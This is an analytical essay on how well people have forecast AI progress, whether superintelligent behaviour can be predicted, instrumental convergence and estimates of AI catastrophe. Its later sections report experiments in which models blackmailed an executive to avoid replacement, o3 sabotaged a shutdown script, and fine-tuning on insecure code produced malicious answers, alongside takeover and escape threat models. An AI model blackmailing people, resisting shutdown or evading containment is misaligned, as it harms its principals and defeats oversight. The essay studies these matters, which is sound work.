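Since 2019, most public forecasters, including many AI researchers, have underestimated what AI would be able to do in text, mathematics and code. Some of the best-known predictions about medicine and driving overestimated it. This record is weaker evidence of who understands AI best, because many predictions didn't specify a date or a measure, and both sides have quoted each other selectively.

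### What Pinker wrote in 2022 and 2023

In his open letter, Alexander claims that with every version of GPT since GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker has found it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent. Pinker was more careful than that in 2022 and 2023, but still too doubtful.

In 2022, Pinker considered whether larger successors to GPT-3 would stop making the simple mistakes that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected. He answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. He also said nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or draft a legal brief, except as a stunt, and blamed its inability to represent intentions. People now use its successors for both, so whatever GPT-3 lacked was not a lasting obstacle.

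Steven Pinker told the Harvard Gazette in *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023) that he had begun his psychology course for 25 years by showing that AI lacked common sense. He had worried that this part of the lecture was now obsolete, so he asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It replied that there was no information about noon. Pinker said this was because no text in its training had made the point explicit.

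In the same interview, Pinker said "I doubt it will improve exponentially" and continued, "but it will improve." Alexander quotes only the first part, leaving out the words that contradict his accusation that Pinker thought further improvement implausible. Pinker also expected companies to reduce the number of blunders without ever eliminating them, which is a fair description of what happened.

The half that Alexander kept has held up poorly on at least one measure. Growth is exponential when something multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, and the length of software task that AI can complete has doubled every few months. On other measures the statement is hard to judge. A test score can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100%. The interviewer introduced the word "exponentially", and neither of them said what would be growing.

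Pinker's boldest claim in the interview was that we will "probably always" have devices that beat people at some challenges and not at others. That is still true in December 2026, but it would have been true after almost any amount of progress, so the claim is not very informative. When he declined Alexander's debate, Pinker wrote that bets should be about "verifiable predictions". He was right, but hardly anything he said about AI in 2022 or 2023 was precise enough to bet on.

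### Trophies and grape juice

In one test, Marcus asked GPT-2 how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another, and it got the answer wrong. The Next Web (2020) showed GPT-2 giving Marcus very bad advice about swallowing hydrochloric acid. Later that year, Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story by writing that the person was now dead.

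Marcus saw these failures as evidence for nativism, the view that minds need a good deal of built-in structure. The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* traces this view from Plato to Noam Chomsky and Pinker. If nativism is right, a network that only absorbs text should keep failing in ways a child would not.

Alexander had made the opposite prediction in February 2019. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which he guessed that GPT-2 would fail to add four thousand and eight to two thousand and six. But he thought a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would notice the pattern and succeed. He was right about arithmetic, and GPT-4 also had no trouble with the trophies. By 2022 Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

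Alexander was clearly right about what the models could do. It is less clear that scale alone produced those abilities, because developers also trained later models on human feedback, taught them to reason at length and let them run programs. Some of these additions are arguably the extra machinery that Marcus said the models would need.

The failures also supported two claims that people often treat as one. The claim that GPT-2 can't add trophies is easy to test on the next model, but the claim that it doesn't understand addition can't be tested until somebody says which mistakes a system without understanding would make. Marcus lost the argument about trophies, but people can keep making the claim about understanding indefinitely if no correct answer counts against it.

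In 2022 Pinker said that he saw the problems as scientific probes of whether human language works like GPT-3, and that Marcus and Davis did not have to rest their case on them. That is reasonable, but anyone who treats failures as evidence has to treat passes as evidence too. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 50% chance, and thinks a model would pass a test 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 40% of the time if it were false. A failure should lower the 50% to about 14%, and a pass should raise it to about 69%. Pinker could reply that other facts, such as how much less language a child needs, still outweigh the passes. That seems right to methodical readers on both sides for his question about human language, but it doesn't address the engineering question of what AI can do.

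Aaronson argued against Pinker in that exchange, but his own earlier predictions were no better. He wrote that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution", in a comment reproduced in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022). He used to hear people say that human-level AI would emerge once computers had about as many processing cycles as a brain, and he thought it was one of the stupidest ideas he had ever heard. He had assumed that working out what to do with the cycles might take centuries.

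### The Brier score and the Olympiad gold medal

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems by asking for a probability, a date and a precise outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one from June to October 2022 with 169 people, including experts in subjects such as AI or climate and superforecasters, who have a proven record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. One was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

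A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst. The superforecasters' 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. If no AI had won gold, the same forecast would have scored 0.023², or about 0.0005.

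Forecasters in the tournament also made predictions about three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The table treats each forecast as a yes-or-no prediction of the result AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
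| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Someone who knew nothing could have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Both groups did much worse, and the people with the best general record did worst.

One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, though. A forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 1,000 events, 23 of which happen, is perfectly calibrated. She scores 0.95 on each of those 23 but averages about 0.02 across all 1,000. The errors in the four rows are also related, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably miss on all of them. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Judged on individual forecasts, neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

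The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, either. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

AI systems now make forecasts too, and the same score can be used to compare them with people. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 questions. The best models appeared to beat the ordinary human crowd but did much worse than a group of expert forecasters.

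### Mathematics came decades early

The biggest misses were about research mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the respondents' median date for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

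A panel of 339 experts was closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median member gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. The figure for 2027 was 10%, which scores 0.81. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave 7%.

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were no better. Häggström notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. Days before it, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035. Mowshowitz adds that the estimate had been in the 2040s in July. He also notes that many participants rarely update their forecasts, so the crowd's real opinion was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026. Claude also did badly, giving such an effort a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days and describing anything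 above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

A central estimate of 2035 means that forecasters thought a proof about as likely before 2035 as after, so they may have given some chance to 2026. The smaller that chance was, the worse their forecast, but we can't tell how small it was from the central estimate alone.

A question's exact wording also affects how well a forecast holds up. In another Metaculus question, people forecast when an AI "operating independently" will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2033 in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). By November 2025 it had moved to June 2035, according to Metaculus' *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*, even though AI got much better at mathematics that year. Only 14 people had answered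 at the first date and 20 at the second, so the change may mean nothing. The Riemann proof doesn't meet the question's conditions, because Alpöge guided the work and released it as Lean code. Someone who badly underestimated AI could therefore still be ahead on this question.

Marcus's predictions have a mixed record. In September 2024 he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Todd records that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that followed, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus cites his 2024 prediction that verifiable methods would help mathematics most. He was right about where AI would advance, but he greatly underestimated how fast.

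Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the odds on betting markets that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz, who takes rapid AI progress very seriously, calls the jump an overreaction.

### Radiologists and self-driving cars

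In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still hire radiologists, and the United States has more of them than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the reading of scans.

That defence is partly fair, because within a few years programs matched specialists at spotting some conditions in some kinds of image. But his advice was about the profession, which continued to offer well-paid work over the following decade. Besides reading images, radiologists talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

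Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars are harder to defend. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis the following year. Neither happened on time. Musk underestimated how reliable a car has to be. A car that drives 99.9% of miles without a mistake still makes one every thousand miles, or about a dozen in an ordinary year of driving. Waymo eventually put driverless taxis on the road, so people who said that machines could never drive in a city were also wrong.

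### AI 2027 at the end of 2026

The scenario Alexander helped write came out in April 2025. Pinker quotes its authors as calling 2027 their "modal (most likely) year", with medians "somewhat longer". The difference matters because a forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year for an event and still think it will probably happen later. Suppose she gives it a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% later. Her median is 2029, and she thinks there is a 75% chance that it won't happen by the end of 2027.

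Right after discussing human extinction, Pinker notes that 2027 is about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes from the scenario puts extinction in mid-2030. The scenario gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI to become superhuman. Pinker's summary makes the forecast sound more reckless than it was, much as Alexander's cut makes Pinker sound more stubborn.

Nobody can grade the scenario's central prediction until 2027 is over, but the scenario also included figures for earlier months. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At a constant 65%, events that the scenario places in December 2027 would happen around May 2029. The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting a rate of $38 billion a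 year by September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion, according to Todd.

The authors have also changed their own forecasts several times. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, three of them moved their dates for a superhuman programmer to later years during 2025, and two moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

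The largest change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Critics call these forecasters alarmist, but on this measure they had underestimated how much AI would speed up progress.

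They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecast is bold, and people can check it quite soon. But it depends heavily on one estimate with a very wide range, and people could disagree about what counts as such a slowdown.

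Forecasters should revise their predictions when the evidence changes, but revisions make their records harder to judge. Someone who changes a predicted date from 2027 to 2029 and back can later cite whichever proved more accurate. A fair score uses the forecast that was current at each point in time, including those that turned out to be wrong.

### Hassabis and Musk on AGI

In January 2026 Hassabis said that AI was "nowhere near" AGI and gave even odds of reaching it within the decade. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The change is smaller than it sounds, because even odds by 2030 and an expected date of 2028 or 2029 are only a year or two apart. AI can also be far from AGI in ability and still reach it soon if progress is fast enough. His strict definition of AGI makes the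 forecast more useful, because it makes it hard for him to declare success early.

Musk predicted AGI by the end of 2026, the earliest date listed in *Situational Awareness*, a mid-2026 scorecard of such forecasts. Less than a month remains, and AGI has not arrived by Hassabis's definition. Musk could still claim to have been right, because by the loosest definitions AGI arrived some time ago.

Todd finds that company heads were mostly the only group to overestimate AI progress over the previous 18 months, and only slightly. When they predicted something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months, a much better record than Musk's on cars.

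### Money, jobs and the direction of the errors

Forecasts about the use of AI have a mixed record. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Most also correctly expected AI to have little effect on national output or employment by now.

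People who follow AI closely also predict its progress fairly well over short periods. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. The very large errors, such as the prediction of 2054 for a Millennium problem, came from predictions made many years ahead.

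Since 2019, mistaken predictions about text, mathematics and code have mostly underestimated AI, while the famous mistakes about cars and radiology overestimated it. The evidence of underestimation includes forecasting tournaments and surveys, whereas the evidence of overestimation is a few well-known examples that people remember because they were wrong. Adoption fits neither pattern well, since companies bought AI faster than forecasters expected but radiologists kept their jobs.

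## Can people predict what a more capable mind would do?

Early in his career, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a mind much greater than a human one. His editor, John Campbell, turned it down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge had extrapolated from existing technology, and he came to believe that extrapolation eventually breaks down for every writer who imagines such minds. His account opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI written in large part by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

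Vinge, who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, later applied this idea to the real future. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought the strangest minds would differ from ours in more than speed. For example, he thought a dog's mind would probably never reach a human insight, even if it were sped up enough to do a thousand years of thinking.

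Vinge still made predictions about such minds, including that nobody could keep one locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by guards who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the guards is nearly two years for the prisoner, who would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. Vinge based this prediction on what the prisoner wants and how clever the prisoner is, without saying what the advice would be.

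### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is the standard example in Yudkowsky's theory of this kind of prediction. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. The programmers who built it were much weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance, but they knew it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty means that as an opponent gets better, people become less sure of its moves and more sure of the result.

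Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, so a superintelligence could only draw with them. A reader of that entry objected that people could also get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program by hand. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second for roughly three minutes per move, so a person checking one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to predict a single move. A second computer could do it in minutes, and people often predict an AI's behaviour by running it and watching.

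The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, shows how large the gap between knowing the result and knowing the moves can be. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player's expected score in one game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A club player rated 1500 who faces a chess program rated 3600 can be almost certain that he will lose, but he would have very little idea how. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) records Lc0 as the first program on its list to pass 3600, with a rating of 3610. The player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(2100/400)), or about 0.000006, which is equivalent to one win or two draws in about 178,000 games. Even if he had a 40% chance of guessing each of the program's moves, his chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about one in eight quadrillion.

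The exact figure of 0.000006 is not reliable, though nobody doubts who would win. Elo ratings only compare players within the group whose games produced them, and the top programs mostly play each other. In Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, the best programs are rated from about 3,800 to 4,100, depending on the list. Nobody has played 178,000 games to check the formula at such a large rating gap.

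The player's confidence doesn't come from adding up his guesses about individual moves. Arbital describes a hypothetical program called RandomBlue that picks each move at random, using the probabilities the player would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. The player has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but very different expectations about how the game will go. A move he thought unlikely is probably good for a reason he missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

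In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. One reader replied that this is no more remarkable than predicting the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C, without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader is right, and this helps Yudkowsky's case, because it means that people can predict results without any special insight into a greater mind, as long as they know the goal, which for the thermostat is the temperature it is set to.

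### What chess has and the world lacks

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the code. A language model's goals come from training, so engineers have to find out afterwards what it has learned to pursue. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, describe a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. The robot has learned to pursue the color red, but its trainers assume that its goal is to solve mazes. If it got hold of red paint, it might start painting the floor.

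They also argue that it is circular to predict behaviour from goals if the only evidence of the goals is behaviour. People who say that rabbits want carrots may mean only that rabbits tend to eat them. This objection goes too far. Someone who has watched Garry Kasparov try to win a thousand games can reasonably expect him to try to win the next one. This is ordinary induction from past behaviour, and it works as long as the new situation is similar enough to the old ones. In the example of the robot with the paint, the new situation is too different.

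Kasparov's rating also came from many games with clear results. Benchmarks provide something similar for exams and programming, but nobody has a rating for an AI's ability to run a hospital or win over a government. AI's abilities are so uneven that a high score in mathematics is a poor substitute for such a rating.

Chess has fixed rules. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. An AI agent with an internet connection has far more options. For example, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 when they were supposed to be taking part in a test.

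Even a complete list of an AI's options might not help people predict its choice, because they might not recognise the good ones. Someone trying to cool a house in the 11th century would see the point of bringing in cold water from the river. Arbital notes that a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. They would still feel the cold air if somebody built one. Similarly, people can often check a result they could not have foreseen.

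### Does intelligence bring a desire for power?

Pinker thinks that predictions of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with human nature. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate others. In his view, people often want to dominate each other because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers design AI, so it need not have the same desires. In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker asked whether a machine that surpassed people at "everything" would also have to pursue human goals such as achieving notoriety or vindicating pet ideas.

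Many of his opponents accept the first part of this argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. If Bostrom is right, intelligence makes an AI neither power-hungry nor kind.

The main reply to Pinker is instrumental convergence, an idea that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed. An AI might seek power without desiring it for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that cares only about fetching coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Money, computing power and information also help with almost any goal, so someone who knew nothing about an AI's final goals could still predict some of what it would try to get.

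Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of this claim in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or keep running and settle in whichever of nine other states it likes best. If its preferences are random, each of the ten states is equally likely to be its favourite, so nine out of ten such agents would avoid shutting down. If there were 999 other states, 999 out of 1,000 agents would avoid it.

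Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that this way of counting is unreliable. He replaces the shutdown state with a network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can move around and count sheep but never leave. If there are 91 states in Dreamland and nine outside, the same reasoning implies that 91 out of 100 agents will choose Dreamland, and that engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then the number of states, which the original argument relied on, is a bad guide to what agents will choose.

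Thorstad also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an AI reach its goals, that the AI will seek power, and that it will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He is right that the first claim alone doesn't establish the other two. But his example is less reassuring about AI, because it assumes an agent that already has scruples. Much of the disagreement is about whether training gives AI strong enough scruples.

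Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He measures power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent that stays alive can usually get the same outcomes as if it had died, by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information also adds options without removing any, because the agent can ignore it. These conclusions hold for almost any goals, as long as the agent chooses whatever gives it the best results on average.

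Most real choices close off some options and open others, and power predicts much less about these choices. A version of one of Tarsney's examples has ten possible outcomes. The first choice lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. One agent is happy with any outcome except a single disaster, and another is happy only with a single triumph. The table gives each agent's chance of being happy.

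| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome | Choose any outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that fears one disaster | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Agent that wants one triumph | 11% | 25% | 100% |

The two agents disagree about the first two choices, so someone who doesn't know their goals can't say which choice gives more useful power. Tarsney proves that no general ranking of power can avoid this problem. But absolute power, shown in the last column, would fully satisfy both agents.

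He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It predicts much less about AIs in a world like today's, where many people, companies and states limit each other and seeking power is risky. This narrower claim answers Pinker better than the claim that every clever machine will want to rule. It also means the prediction's strength depends partly on how much power people leave within an AI's reach.

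### Limits that apply to any mind

People can also predict some things a superintelligence will not do, whatever its goals. For example, it will not predict chaotic systems far ahead, because tiny uncertainties in them grow exponentially until prediction fails. Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about 10 days, a detailed simulation forecasts the weather worse than the historical averages for the same place.

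AI Impacts works out the limit for an idealised game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs of radius 2 cm, set 5 cm apart. If the ball is slightly off its expected path, it hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles this error in direction, and the ball drifts further off course on its way to the next disc. With these measurements, the error in position grows at least fivefold (2 × 5/2) at every bounce.

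Suppose the initial error is only the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres. After 12 bounces it is 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. Someone who can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and a machine a million times more precise can predict only about 12.

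Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, which mostly avoids the chaos. A superintelligence could use the same strategy. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, though they say nobody knows how much of the brain's activity is chaotic. Even if much of it is, a manipulator might not need to predict any one person precisely. Advertisers can estimate fairly well how many customers will respond to a discount without knowing what any particular customer will do.

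Kelly and Pinker both argue that the need for experiments sets another limit. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds is poisonous, and a test on any mixture shows whether the poison is in it. Testing the compounds one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A clever researcher can test half of them together, then half of whichever group contains the poison, and so on, finding it in at most ten tests. No mind could guarantee finding it in nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 2^9 = 512 possibilities. If each test takes a week, even a superintelligence needs ten weeks to be sure of finding the poison, unless it can run more tests side by side or already knows something about the compounds.

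*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes an argument that computation also limits prediction, because exact simulations become exponentially harder as they look further ahead and errors build up in approximate ones. Past some point, extra intelligence would therefore add little to an agent's ability to predict the world. All these limits are evidence against the idea of an omniscient AI, which Pinker attributes to his opponents, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI could not far surpass people. In the poison example, the clever researcher was about 50 times faster than the careless one without breaking any limit.

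### Could prediction be impossible in principle?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take nearly the opposite view from Yudkowsky. They suspect that intelligence itself makes a system hard to predict, and that people may never be able to predict systems more intelligent than they are. They see this as a deeper problem than giving AI good goals, because nobody can confirm that an AI's goals are good without predicting what it will do.

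Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) proved that no general test can correctly sort every possible AI into safe and unsafe. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every possible program. An AI could run some other program and start hurting people if that program ever stops. Anyone who could always tell whether such an AI was safe could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

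The proof is correct, but it shows very little about any particular AI. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, an engineer could also design a machine that acts as a calculator only if some other program eventually stops. So no general test can identify every reliable calculator, but people still build reliable calculators. Developers need to assess only the systems they intend to use.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore offer their own argument that no fairly simple method can predict with certainty whether a sufficiently intelligent AI will decide to do harm. They assume that no intelligent agent can know for certain what it will decide before thinking it through. If such a method existed, the AI could use it on itself and learn its decision in advance, which contradicts the assumption.

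This argument depends heavily on the word "certainty", as they acknowledge. People often know roughly what they will decide, and one of the examples given is someone who is fairly confident they won't have ice cream for dinner. A method that was right 99.9% of the time would not contradict the assumption. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt anyone who promises a provably safe AI, but not someone who expects to lose to a chess program.

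They reply that when the stakes are so high, probabilities aren't good enough unless the method has a provable margin of error. They also cite a 1970 theorem, which they take to imply that controlling a system requires a model as complex as the system. The demand for error margins is reasonable, and nobody can meet it for today's AI. The appeal to the theorem is less convincing, because a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without any model of the people and computers warming it, and a passenger can predict where a driver is going with a model far simpler than the driver's brain.

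### What training and tests reveal

An AI's developers know what they trained it on and can watch what it does, so they don't have to treat it as a mind picked at random. Tarsney argues that predicting an agent's choices can require a lot of information about the process that produced its goals, and developers have some of that information. It already helps them predict a model's ability, which is easier than predicting what the model will try to do. For example, the demand ratings devised by Zhou and colleagues predict a model's successes fairly well even on unfamiliar benchmarks.

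Thorstad describes a simple program that learned to open chests with keys. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems get more capable and train on a wider range of situations. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o whether it would act like the superintelligence in Russell's story, which is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because the aim was to save lives. This is decent evidence that language models won't interpret instructions absurdly literally. It is weaker evidence of how they will act, because a model can give the right answer to an ethical question and still behave badly.

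In June 2025 Anthropic put 16 leading models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model found out that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Some models noted that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in a real office. Still, the experiment shows that models with harmless assigned goals sometimes protect themselves at other people's expense, as instrumental convergence predicts.

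Another experiment from 2025 shows how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 some mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut it down before it finished. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Either a drive to survive or an attempt to finish the task could have explained this. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped. An AI that wanted to survive for its own sake would probably have continued, so the model had apparently been trying to complete its task under instructions that didn't make clear which one mattered more.

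Knowing exactly how a model was trained doesn't always let people predict what it will do. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of answers that contained insecure code and didn't mention the security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The result surprised the researchers, even though they had chosen every training example themselves. When they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. Developers can now watch for this problem, but they learned about it from an experiment rather than from a theory of what training does.

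Testing can give some of the error margins that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask for, at least when the tests resemble real use. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below three in 10,000. That would be reassuring for a model that does ten jobs a day, but one that does a million could still misbehave up to 300 times a day.

The tests also have to look real to the model. In a variant of Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 could consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in less than 7% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. A more capable model will probably be better at recognising tests, so developers can't assume that its good behaviour in tests will continue in real use.

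## Can the chance of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

A p(doom) is one person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many people have given one, but their estimates differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, and nobody has a tested way to choose between them. This disagreement matters a great deal when deciding whether to take expensive precautions, but little when the precautions are cheap.

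### What the numbers refer to

Some of the spread comes from people predicting different events. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth, with people no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks many deaths would be reasonably likely, but his definition doesn't require them.

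EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within a year and nearly 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. If both figures rest on the same assumptions, he must expect the danger to grow. A constant risk of 10% a year would give only a 27% chance over three years, so the risk would have to be about 25% in each of the second and third years.

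Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming year at "maybe 20%" in a post quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026). His figure covers death, enslavement, and wars or released bioweapons that would stop people living normally.

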